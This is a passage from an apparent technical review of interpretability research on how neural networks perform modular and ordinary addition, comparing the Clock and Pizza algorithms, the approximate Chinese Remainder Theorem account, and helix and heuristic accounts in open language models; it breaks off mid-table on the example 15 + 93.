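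*Modular addition without black-boxes* found a larger role for this correction. Its main network also had constant attention, yet the Clock formula fitted its logits better than the Pizza formula, with R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. The Pizza formula fitted better, at 0.99 against 0.85, for the part of the logits that came from the absolute-value component of the ReLU. The paper attributes the discrepancy to a secondary frequency in each neuron, usually twice the main one, which strengthens the signal for nearly opposite pairs as an accompanying pizza does.

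The correction can hide the Pizza pattern even when the accompanying pizza is only 0.4 times as strong as the main one. The combined signal then stays between 0.4 and 0.71 for every pair, whereas the main pizza's signal alone ranges from 0 to 1. *Modular addition without black-boxes* used a weight decay of 0.01, compared with 2 for Zhong and colleagues, which may be why the correction survived in its network. The correction also makes distance irrelevance a less reliable test, because a network can average and double in the way that defines a Pizza and still produce logits that look like a Clock's.

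### Between Pizza and Clock

Models A and B are two ends of a range. To study the networks in between, Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting called the attention rate, α. They replaced the attention weights M in each head with

αM + (1 − α)J

where every entry of J is 1. At α = 0 this is Model A's constant attention, and at α = 1 it is Model B's ordinary attention. The researchers trained many one-layer networks at random attention rates, some with the same width as Models A and B (128 entries in each embedding) and others with widths from 32 to 512. For the analysis, they kept only networks that got every unseen sum right and had circular embeddings.

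Most of these networks were Pizzas at low attention rates and Clocks at high ones. Zhong and colleagues compare this change to a phase transition, such as the freezing of water, because it occurred around a fairly definite rate. The rate at which it occurred was higher for wider networks, so at the same attention rate, a narrower network could be a Clock and a wider one a Pizza.

Zhong and colleagues explain this by noting that a wider network's linear layers produce longer vectors and can do more, while each attention weight remains a single number. If this trend continued, a sufficiently wide network should become a Pizza even with ordinary attention. The researchers tried this at a width of 1,024 and, "after several tries", obtained a circular network with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. A Pizza therefore does not require constant attention, but the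 need for several tries suggests that width makes a Pizza possible without guaranteeing it.

Some networks had scores between those of a typical Clock and a typical Pizza. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these may be hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. But intermediate scores could also come from Pizzas with strong accompanying pizzas. Confirming that a particular network is a hybrid would require analyzing each of its circles separately.

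A network can also change during training. One with ordinary attention showed a Pizza-like pattern in its logits early on, but the pattern gradually disappeared. Someone who examined the network only then might have classified it differently.

The two algorithms and the transition between them still appeared when the researchers replaced the ReLU with the smoother GeLU function, when they gave the first and second numbers separate embeddings, and when they added an equals sign to the input, as Nanda and colleagues had done.

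### Networks without clear circles

The transition from Pizza to Clock describes only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Of the one-layer networks that got every unseen sum right, 34.31 per cent had circular embeddings. The proportion was 9.95 per cent with two layers, 11.55 per cent with three and 6.08 per cent with four.

The researchers measured each network's circularity by taking the first four principal components of its embeddings, calculating how much of each component a single wave could account for, and averaging the four results. They counted a network as circular if the average was at least 99.5 per cent. Models A and B both scored about 99.8 per cent.

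This threshold is strict. A network with an average of 98 per cent would count as non-circular even though its components were very nearly waves, so some of the two-thirds of one-layer networks classed as non-circular may still have had something resembling a circle. Others were clearly different. In one, the numbers formed something like a straight line along the first component once the researchers had reordered them. In another, they traced a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these networks to later work.

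McCracken and colleagues attribute the looping curves to plots that mix two frequencies. If one axis shows a wave of one frequency and the other axis shows a wave of another, the points trace a Lissajous curve, even though the network contains two ordinary circles. In the network they examined, every pair of components with the same frequency formed a circle, and every other pair formed a Lissajous curve.

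However, this explanation does not account for low circularity scores, because Zhong and colleagues scored each component separately, and a single wave gets a perfect score whatever its partner is. The low-scoring components must have been something other than single waves, possibly mixtures. When two circles are about equally strong, principal component analysis has no basis for separating them and may blend their waves. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that principal components only loosely matched the circles identified by Fourier analysis. Some of the non-circular networks may therefore contain circles that the measure missed. Finding out how many do would require a Fourier analysis of the same networks and a test of whether their answers depend on the frequencies it finds.

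Later researchers have given these networks much less attention than the Clock and the Pizza. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes a two-dimensional circle as a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition, and cites Zhong and colleagues as part of the evidence. But by Zhong and colleagues' own measure, most of the networks that learned the task were not circular. Their paper contains many circular networks only because they selected them.

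### What depends on the architecture and what on the seed

Zhong and colleagues' main experiments show most clearly that the architecture affects whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza. They give less clear evidence that the choice is random, because they varied the attention rate, and sometimes the width, along with the random seed, which determines the starting weights and often also the choice of training sums.

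Zhong and colleagues' networks without attention provide more evidence of this effect. In some of them, they added the two embeddings before the first ReLU layer, which leaves only the sum, much as constant attention does. In others, they concatenated the embeddings, placing one after the other in a longer vector, so that the network could apply different weights to a and b. The concatenated networks had much higher distance irrelevance and were more often non-circular.

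Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, confirmed this contrast on a larger scale. They trained 703 networks of each type on addition modulo 59 and calculated gradient symmetricity over all roughly 205,000 combinations of a, b and c, whereas Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100. Networks that added the embeddings had high symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, and networks that concatenated them were near the opposite extreme on both measures.

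*Modular addition without black-boxes* compared 151 networks that had the same architecture, with constant attention, and the same training settings, but different random seeds. Most had three to five main frequencies, and across all the networks these were spread roughly evenly over the possible values. The networks varied less in how they used their frequencies. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, apart from neurons whose largest component was a constant. In another 27, fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons were exceptions. Of the 100 networks without exceptions, 78 also closely matched the doubling of phases for all their main frequencies. Constant attention therefore usually led to the same mechanism, though the evidence for it was weaker in a substantial minority of networks.

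Ding and colleagues investigated how the seed determines which frequencies a network keeps. Their networks had no attention and concatenated the two embeddings. Of the many frequencies in the random starting embeddings, only three to five survived training. The researchers trained 50 networks from each of ten sets of starting embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the training sums. Frequencies that were stronger at the start survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85.

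They then changed the starting strength of a single frequency. It survived almost every time when they made it much stronger than the others, and rarely when they made it much weaker, so starting strength affects the outcome rather than just predicting it. But it does not fully determine the outcome. A classifier that used each frequency's starting strength and its rate of change in the first few steps was right about whether the frequency would survive 83.8 per cent of the time.

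With ordinary attention, the seed seems to have a greater effect on the mechanism. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that their 703 networks of this type ranged widely between the two extremes on both measures, and that many had scores similar to those of networks with constant attention. They put the size of the differences between groups on a common scale, where a larger number means that two groups' scores are further apart:

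| Groups compared | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings added or concatenated | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Constant or ordinary attention | 0.78 | 0.21 |

Constant and ordinary attention produced different scores on average, but the difference was much smaller than between adding and concatenating. This was especially true of distance irrelevance, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the decisive sign of a Pizza. Neither measure could always identify which type of attention a network had. Comparing one Model A with one Model B therefore exaggerates how cleanly the architecture divides these networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and conclude that the Clock and the Pizza are not separate algorithms.

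## The argument that Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

Most of the argument that the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm comes from two papers by overlapping teams. In May 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued that both kinds of network carry out the same abstract procedure, which they named the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. In December, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that the two also represent pairs of numbers in nearly the same geometric shape. The December claim is more specific, because very different circuits can fit one abstract description.

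### Neurons as pairs of waves

McCracken and colleagues begin with what they call the simple neuron. Its input, before the ReLU, is the sum of two waves with the same frequency f, one in each of the numbers to be added:

cos(2πf(a − s)/p) + cos(2πf(b − t)/p)

The waves peak at a = s and b = t. The neuron's output weights form a third wave of the same frequency, which peaks at the answer s + t. A neuron with s = 5 and t = 9 is therefore most active for 5 + 9 and adds most to the logit of 14.

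Neurons with different frequencies look unlike each other when plotted against the numbers in their usual order. McCracken and colleagues remove this difference by reordering the numbers, which they call remapping. For example, suppose a network adds modulo 59 and one of its neurons has frequency 17. Adding 7 to a number moves it only a 59th of a turn round that neuron's circle, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than 2 × 59. Listing the numbers as 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on, wrapping round at 59, therefore turns the neuron's jagged wave into a smooth one with frequency 1. A step of 20 does the same for frequency 3, and a step of 4 for frequency 44.

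After remapping, a few example neurons from Zhong and colleagues' Model A and Model B looked almost identical to each other and to a neuron from a network without attention. For a broader test, McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers, ten for each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They then replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves. For a large share of the combinations, all ten networks still got every sum right. In transformers, the fit for neurons after the first layer often needed an extra wave in a + b.

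The fit was worse in narrow networks, where neurons often had a weaker second frequency. McCracken and colleagues emphasise that this fades as the layer gets wider. But in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, the second frequency was strong enough at a width of 512 neurons to make a Pizza's logits resemble a Clock's, so a model that ignores it omits something that affects the logits.

### The Chinese Remainder Theorem, exact and approximate

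The Chinese Remainder Theorem is an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, a number from 0 to 11 is fully determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. This gives another way to add 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock:

- Modulo 3, the numbers are 2 and 0, so the sum is 2. The possible answers are 2, 5, 8 and 11.
- Modulo 4, the numbers are 0 and 2, so the sum is again 2. The possible answers are 2, 6 and 10.

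Only 2 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that all have the same remainder.

A network could do this with waves. On the 12-hour clock, a wave with frequency 4 repeats every three numbers, so it has the same value at 2, 5, 8 and 11. A wave with frequency 3 repeats every four numbers, so it has the same value at 2, 6 and 10. If the right answer is 2 and both waves peak there with a height of 1, the network can add them to give 2 a score of 2 and every other number a score of at most 1.

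A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so there are no such lists. McCracken and colleagues substitute approximate cosets, which contain the numbers within some number of steps of each other on the remapped circle. Suppose the right answer is 30. Going two steps in each direction gives these sets for Model A's three main frequencies:

| Frequency | Step | Numbers closest to 30 |
|---|---|---|
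| 17 | 7 | 16, 23, 30, 37, 44 |
| 3 | 20 | 49, 10, 30, 50, 11 |
| 44 | 4 | 22, 26, 30, 34, 38 |

Again, only 30 is in every set. But the limit of two steps is arbitrary, and the definition allows an approximate coset of any size. A wave that peaks at 30 stays above zero for 14 steps in each direction, which covers 29 of the 59 numbers. Nine numbers are in all three of these larger sets: 6, 10, 26, 27, 30, 33, 34, 50 and 54.

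In the exact theorem, each remainder rules out candidates completely, but in the approximate version each frequency only lowers their scores. The network therefore has to add up the scores and cannot just check which numbers the sets have in common. In McCracken and colleagues' template, the network chooses a small number of frequencies, has neurons respond to approximate cosets that contain the answer, and combines their contributions.

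### How many frequencies are enough

The exact theorem never needs many remainders, because a number p has at most log₂ p prime factors. McCracken and colleagues derive a similar result for the approximate version. If a network uses m random frequencies of equal strength, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

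With ρ = 0.5 and δ ≈ 0.156, this reduces to m > ln p. The threshold is about 4.1 frequencies for a modulus of 59 and about 8.5 for a modulus of 4,999. The derivation uses several approximations, so the threshold is a rule of thumb and may not hold for a particular network.

McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in trained networks without attention for moduli up to 4,999, and in trained transformers with either constant or ordinary attention for moduli up to 4,013. The moduli included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. In all three types of network, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted.

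Networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embedding are an important exception because they learn every available frequency. The 512 neurons in He and colleagues' network for addition modulo 23 covered all 11 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a trained embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful. They do not know why this happens, and their formula explains only why a handful is enough.

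The evidence that networks learn something like the Chinese Remainder Theorem is mixed. In 5,000 networks trained on addition modulo 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, frequencies that give exact cosets appeared more often than others, and McCracken and colleagues take this as strong support for their account. With a modulus of 91, which is 7 × 13, all frequencies appeared about equally often over 100,000 training runs. They take this as support too, arguing that networks learn the same thing whether or not the modulus is prime. If either outcome would have counted as support, neither result is a demanding test of the template.

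### The shape of the activations

Zhong and colleagues describe a Clock's MLP as receiving the summed angle and a Pizza's as receiving the midpoint. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this by grouping neurons with the same frequency. For each pair of inputs, they treated the input values of each group's neurons as the coordinates of a point, then examined the shape formed by the points for all 3,481 pairs.

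The researchers proved that for simple neurons the shape depends on the phases of the two waves. If the two waves in each neuron peak at the same value (s = t), the points form a disc, and each position on the disc is the sum of the two points on the circle, or twice their midpoint, as a Pizza requires. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons retain the positions of a and b separately, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case produces the Clock's circle of summed angles. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

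Model B, Zhong and colleagues' standard example of a Clock, seems to support this. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded it and examined its neurons with frequency 21. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed a disc much like Model A's. A network that concatenated its embeddings needed four dimensions, as a torus does.

For a larger comparison, they used 703 networks of each of four types and recorded the pair of inputs that made each neuron most active. If a neuron's phases are equal, the two inputs in that pair are the same. They then measured how far apart the resulting distributions were, on a scale where 0 means identical:

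| Types of network compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.03 |
| Embeddings added and constant attention | 0.10 |
| Embeddings added and ordinary attention | 0.12 |
| Ordinary attention and embeddings concatenated | 0.17 |
| Constant attention and embeddings concatenated | 0.20 |
| Embeddings added and embeddings concatenated | 0.29 |

The supposed Pizzas and Clocks are the closest pair. The difference between them is still statistically significant, but with samples of 20,000 points, even a very small difference would be.

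Another test counted the holes in each shape, in networks with one to three layers and 100 random seeds for each. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the networks that added their embeddings mostly produced discs, while the networks that concatenated their embeddings produced tori. All four types moved towards a circle in later layers.

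However, the two kinds of transformer differ in some ways. In networks with ordinary attention, some neurons also carried a wave in a + b before the MLP. Producing that wave requires multiplication, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention in these networks as a nonlinearity too weak to produce it in every neuron. Gradient symmetricity also separates the two groups much better than phases do. It registers effects that act through the attention weights, whereas the disc describes only the activations that real inputs produce. A network could therefore have a Pizza's disc and still respond to changes in its embeddings more like a Clock. Networks with ordinary attention seem to pass mostly midpoints to the MLP, along with a small amount of what Zhong and colleagues called a Clock.

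### From many neurons to one answer

If both kinds of transformer mainly supply midpoints, one account of the MLP might cover both. *Modular addition without black-boxes* provides the most exact account so far, though only for constant attention. For a circle with w = 2πk/p, the integral that the neurons approximate, over all phases φ from −π to π, is:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

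Each neuron contributes one rectangle under this curve. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's position and height, and the neuron's weights determine its width.

The researchers supported this account by using it to calculate a limit on the MLP's error directly from the weights, without running the network on every pair of inputs. The limit was between 48 and 70 per cent of the integral's typical size, roughly 10 to 16 times the actual error. This is loose, but a wrong account would probably not have produced a useful limit. Among the 100 networks that best fitted the description, the actual errors were below 10 per cent for 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency.

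He and colleagues describe the same pooling of neurons as majority voting. They use squaring in place of the ReLU, which makes the algebra exact. A neuron with phase φ then adds the following to the logit of c:

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets peaks at the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase, so they cancel when the network sums neurons that share a frequency and have evenly spread phases. The sum therefore gives a reliable answer even though no single neuron does.

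The factor in front does not cancel. He and colleagues proved that, when every frequency is equally represented, this factor creates false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the highest logit is at 14, with smaller peaks at 10 and 18. The network never removes the false peaks, but larger weights make them harmless by widening the gap between them and the correct peak.

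A similar calculation for an ordinary Pizza, which uses absolute values, gives false peaks about a third as high as the true one. An accompanying pizza 0.4 times as strong as the main one would nearly eliminate them. When a network has only a few frequencies, the pattern is less regular, and other wrong answers can score higher than 2a and 2b.

He and colleagues trace the variety among neurons to competition between frequencies during training. This competition runs almost independently in each neuron, so different frequencies win in different neurons. Each frequency has a phase misalignment, which is the gap between its output phase and twice its input phase. The frequency's strength grows at a rate proportional to the cosine of this gap, and the gap closes at a rate proportional to its sine.

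### One algorithm in different circuits

*Grokking Can Be Steered* offers a clearer case of one algorithm with several circuits. Its networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Ordinary training sends much larger corrections to some neurons than to others. The researchers rescaled the corrections so that every neuron in the first layer received one of the same size, without changing its direction. They then calculated an effective number of neurons from the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights:

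effective number = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

This measure equals 256 if all the neurons have outgoing weights of the same size, and 1 if a single neuron has all the weight. Equal corrections raised it from about 154 to 254, while accuracy on unseen sums fell slightly, from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. Applying the same change to a network that had already learned to add spread its computation over nearly the whole layer within 300 epochs.

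The resulting circuits responded differently to damage and retraining. When the smallest neurons were removed first, the concentrated circuit could lose 62 per cent of its neurons before accuracy fell below 90 per cent, while the distributed circuit could lose only 20 per cent. The concentrated circuit also learned subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for the distributed one, largely because it had nearly unused neurons to use. The distributed circuit was more robust to random damage.

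The evidence that both circuits use the same algorithm is good but incomplete. In each network, a fitted sum of waves in a + b − c got every unseen sum right. But those waves explained only 57 per cent of the variation in the concentrated network's logits and 42 per cent in the distributed network's. The remaining variation had little in common across training runs, so it probably doesn't come from a second shared method.

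The researchers treated the Pizza as a different algorithm and tested for it. They ruled it out because distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in the ordinary and rescaled networks, and adding the Pizza formula explained at most another 0.12 per cent of the variation, compared with 19 per cent for an artificial Pizza. The Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms by this narrower standard, but one by McCracken and colleagues' standard.

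### An earlier unification that failed

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) was an earlier attempt to unify results of this kind. It proposed that networks use one general algorithm for modular addition and for combining permutations, which are rearrangements of a list. McCracken and colleagues describe this algorithm as an extension of the Clock. The network represents each permutation as a matrix and combines two permutations by multiplying their matrices, just as the Clock combines two rotations.

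A year later, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues trained networks on permutations under the same conditions and found a different mechanism. McCracken and colleagues say these networks used cosets, such as the set of all permutations that put a particular item in a particular place. They regard this finding as a refutation of the general algorithm.

They now propose approximate cosets as the common element instead, and conjecture that networks use them for all tasks of this type, called group multiplication. Their experiments covered only modular addition. They rely on Stander and colleagues for permutations, and acknowledge that they did not test the many groups in between. The earlier proposal also seemed to fit both tasks until other researchers examined the circuits more closely.

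### Whether one template can explain different errors

Zhong and colleagues' formulas for the Clock and Pizza logits differ only in a factor that depends on a − b, but that factor has large effects. With frequencies 17, 3 and 44, a perfect Clock gives the right answer a logit about 1.06 higher than the best wrong answer for every pair of inputs. A perfect Pizza has the same lead when the two inputs are equal, but only 0.14 when they are 2 apart. With a little noise, the Pizza's errors would therefore be concentrated on particular sums, unlike the Clock's.

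The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem does not predict this. It specifies frequencies and approximate cosets, which both networks have. McCracken and colleagues derived the number of frequencies a network needs by modelling the logits as a sum of cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p) terms, which is the Clock formula. The most quantitative part of their theory therefore omits the difference it would need to explain.

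Their proof that neurons activate on approximate cosets does not help the argument either, because, as they point out, it applies to any neuron that responds as a sine wave. The substantive finding is that the neurons do respond this way, and their experiments give good evidence for it. They also place the template at the "computational level", a term from cognitive science for a description of what problem a system solves rather than how it solves it. If the template is that kind of description, two networks could share it and still use different algorithms.

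The results of Zhong and colleagues' intervention on Models A and B are also hard to reconcile with the claim that Clock and Pizza are entirely one algorithm. When they kept only one circle, Model A failed at particular differences between the inputs, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Yet Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc in both models. One possible explanation is that the disc gives almost no signal when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. For those pairs, even the small wave in a + b, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the overall variation, could determine the answer. Removing that wave from Model B and repeating the intervention would test this explanation.

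The best reply on behalf of unification relies on phases rather than on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose that all neurons are simple neurons, that squaring replaces the ReLU, and that phases are evenly spread. Adding up the neurons of one frequency gives these logits, apart from a common scale:

Equal phases: cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(w(2a − c)) + ½ cos(w(2b − c))

Independent phases: cos(w(a + b − c))

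When the two phases are equal, the logits have the false peaks that He and colleagues found, and the signal weakens as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. When the phases are independent, the logits match the Clock formula, even though no attention head multiplies anything. One family of neurons can produce both error patterns, depending on how closely the two phases agree. This dependence on phase is also consistent with the high distance irrelevance in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, whose networks received their two inputs separately and could give them different phases.

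This reply preserves much of what the unifiers wanted, but the main split is now between discs and tori. That split depends more on whether a network can treat its two inputs separately than on whether its attention is constant. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put both shapes in one class, since a disc is a flattened projection of a torus. But the projection discards the separate positions of a and b, and predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether the network has kept those positions.

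## Two descriptions of addition in open language models

Most research on ordinary addition in language models uses open models, whose weights anyone can download. In 2024 and early 2025, two teams analysed nearly the same models and reached conclusions that look incompatible. One concluded that the models place numbers on circles and add by rotating around them, as in the Clock algorithm. The other found a large collection of rules of thumb and no coherent algorithm.

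### Long waves for size, short waves for remainders

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported wave-like features in an older model, GPT-2-XL, before either conclusion about these models. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. After further training on sums of two numbers up to 260, it got 99.74 per cent of unseen sums right. It has a single token for each number up to 520, so it must produce the whole answer at once.

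The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate layer as if the later layers did not exist. Between layers 20 and 30, the number with the highest logit was usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer. They then applied the method to individual MLP and attention layers. Some layers raised the logits of all numbers close to the answer, and others raised the logits of all numbers with the same remainder as the answer after division by a number such as 2, 5 or 10. The researchers call the first approximation and the second classification. For "Put together 15 and 93", where the answer is 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers, and the attention in layer 40 raised the logits of numbers with the same remainder as 108 after division by 5 and by 10.

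Both patterns are waves across the possible answers. A wave with period 2 can peak at every even number, while one with period 520 has a single broad peak. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. When the researchers kept only the wave with period 2, the model's answer had the correct parity (odd or even) 99.59 per cent of the time. When they kept only the wave with period 520, more than 96 per cent of the model's answers were wrong, but they clustered around the correct answer.

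To test what the waves do, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long or the short ones from the layers' outputs, with the boundary at a period of about 10. Accuracy, which was 99.7 per cent with nothing removed, changed as follows:

| Waves removed | From MLPs only | From attention only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the MLPs, the model still got the last digit right but was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in attention, it was off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer and attention mainly computes remainders.

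The last column of the table suggests that the division between attention and the MLPs is less clean. Removing short waves from the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points if attention still has them, but by about 51 points if it does not. The MLPs evidently supply remainders too, but ablating the MLPs alone reveals little of their contribution because attention still supplies remainders.

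Zhou and colleagues also found short waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, two open models they had not trained further. They could not look inside GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but the errors they recorded from both were all multiples of 10. A model that computed the last digit exactly and the size roughly would make such errors, but so would a model that handled each digit separately and got the tens digit wrong.

### Numbers on a helix

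In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion parameters. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent.

In GPT-J's residual stream, one component grew steadily with the number, and others rose and fell with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A straight line and a circle together make a helix. On a helix with period 10, the numbers climb like the steps of a spiral staircase, and those with the same last digit are directly above one another. Kantamneni and Tegmark's "generalized helix" has several circles that share one line:

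vector for a ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with a cosine and a sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The fit includes a period of 100, partly because that period was strong in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

They used patching to test whether the model relies on the helix. In a sum with a different first number, they replaced that number's vector with the helix's version of a and measured how much the logit of a + b rose. For comparison, they tried the original vector, its first nine principal components, circles without the line, and a polynomial in a. In GPT-J, the largest average rise at any layer was:

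| Vector inserted | Rise in the logit of a + b |
|---|---|
| Original vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovered more than the principal components did, even though the principal components are the best possible summary of the activations for their number of dimensions. It therefore seems to capture the part of the vector that matters for adding. It also worked for numbers left out of the fitting, while a helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the principal components did better, so the helix probably does not capture everything the models represent about numbers.

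Adding two lengths needs no trigonometry, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a line alone is enough for addition. Their line fitted GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80 per cent right. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a small error is enough to mistake one for another, whereas on the circle with period 10 they are 36 degrees apart.

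### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark also claim that the model turns the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b. They traced this in GPT-J, whose MLPs are simpler than Llama's. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Patching 20 of the model's 448 attention heads had 83.9 per cent of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 of its 28 MLPs had 95 per cent of the effect of patching all 28.

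GPT-J uses attention and MLPs differently from GPT-2-XL. In GPT-J, attention mostly moves information, and the MLPs do most of the computation for both size and remainders.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied individual neurons in GPT-J. With about 1 per cent of them active and the rest held at their average values, the model still solved 80 per cent of the addition problems. The input to each of these active neurons was roughly a sum of waves in a, b and a + b, with the same periods as the helix. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the same neurons' real inputs.

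They could not find the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the MLPs use the angle-addition identities, but they did not isolate the necessary products, and they note that the network could reach the same result in other ways, such as the Pizza's method of doubling an angle. Their evidence supports helices for a and b, followed by a helix for a + b. It does not show that the model uses a Clock to get from the first two to the third, even though they use that name for the whole procedure.

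The evidence is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. The helix fitted its input numbers well, but the helix for a + b affected its answers less than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of their input, give it additional methods. This explanation is a little puzzling, because a Clock itself needs multiplication.

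### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already analysed GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. They studied all four basic operations on numbers up to 300 and reported most of their results for Llama-3-8B.

To locate the circuit, they patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time, using a second problem with a different answer, and calculated

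effect = ½ × [(P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r)]

Here r is the right answer to the first problem and r′ the answer to the second. P and P* are the probabilities before and after the replacement. The effect is large if the replacement makes r′ more probable or r less probable.

The circuit for addition needed only six attention heads. Three of them, which also served the other operations, copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position. From layer 16 onwards, the MLPs at that position produced the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.97 for addition and 0.96 on average over the four operations. Faithfulness remained high when they kept only 200 neurons, roughly 1.5 per cent, in each of the later MLP layers.

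Faithfulness here compares the right answer's logit with the highest logit. A score of 0.96 does not mean that the circuit gets 96 per cent of problems right, because a wrong answer can have a slightly higher logit. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that deleting some neurons in GPT-J raised the right answer's average logit without improving accuracy.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Many plots showed bands, stripes or grids that matched a simple rule. The main types, with examples from addition in Llama-3-8B, were:

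| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The answer is between 240 and 270 |
| Remainder | The first number leaves 2 after division by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The answer has 6 as its tens digit |

They call these rules heuristics. A neuron that responds to a property of the answer often raises the logits of all answers with that property. A neuron that responds to a single input number often supplies information to later layers instead. On this account, many neurons each raise the answer's logit slightly, and together they make it the highest, without any single neuron computing the answer.

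The researchers classified the neurons automatically. For each rule, they counted the problems that fit it, took the same number of problems from the top of the neuron's ranking, and measured the overlap. They assigned the rule to the neuron if the overlap was at least 60 per cent. By this test, 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. The test is much stricter for some rules than for others, because a neuron that responded at random would overlap by about 10 per cent with a rule about the last digit but by about 50 per cent with a rule about whether the answer is even.

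The ablations provide better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on problems that fit its rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy usually fell less on other problems. A second experiment removed neurons chosen for each problem according to the rules it satisfied. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons assigned to other rules. A neuron's label therefore helps to predict which problems it matters for.

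The heuristics explained errors less well. On average, problems that Llama-3-8B got wrong matched more heuristic neurons than those it got right, and the neurons' total support for the right answer was only slightly lower.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, using copies saved every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. On average, 79 per cent of the heuristic neurons' contribution at each stage came from neurons that would keep their role to the end. At every stage, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The team found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. But the first copy they examined could already do arithmetic well, so they could have missed a method that disappeared before step 23,000.

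### The sum 15 + 93 under both descriptions

On the helix, the model adds the positions along the line and the angles on each circle:

| Part of the helix | 15 | 93 | Sum | What the sum indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 15 | 93 | 108 | Rough size |
| Period 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | Even |
| Period 5 | 0° | 216° | 216° | Remainder 3 |
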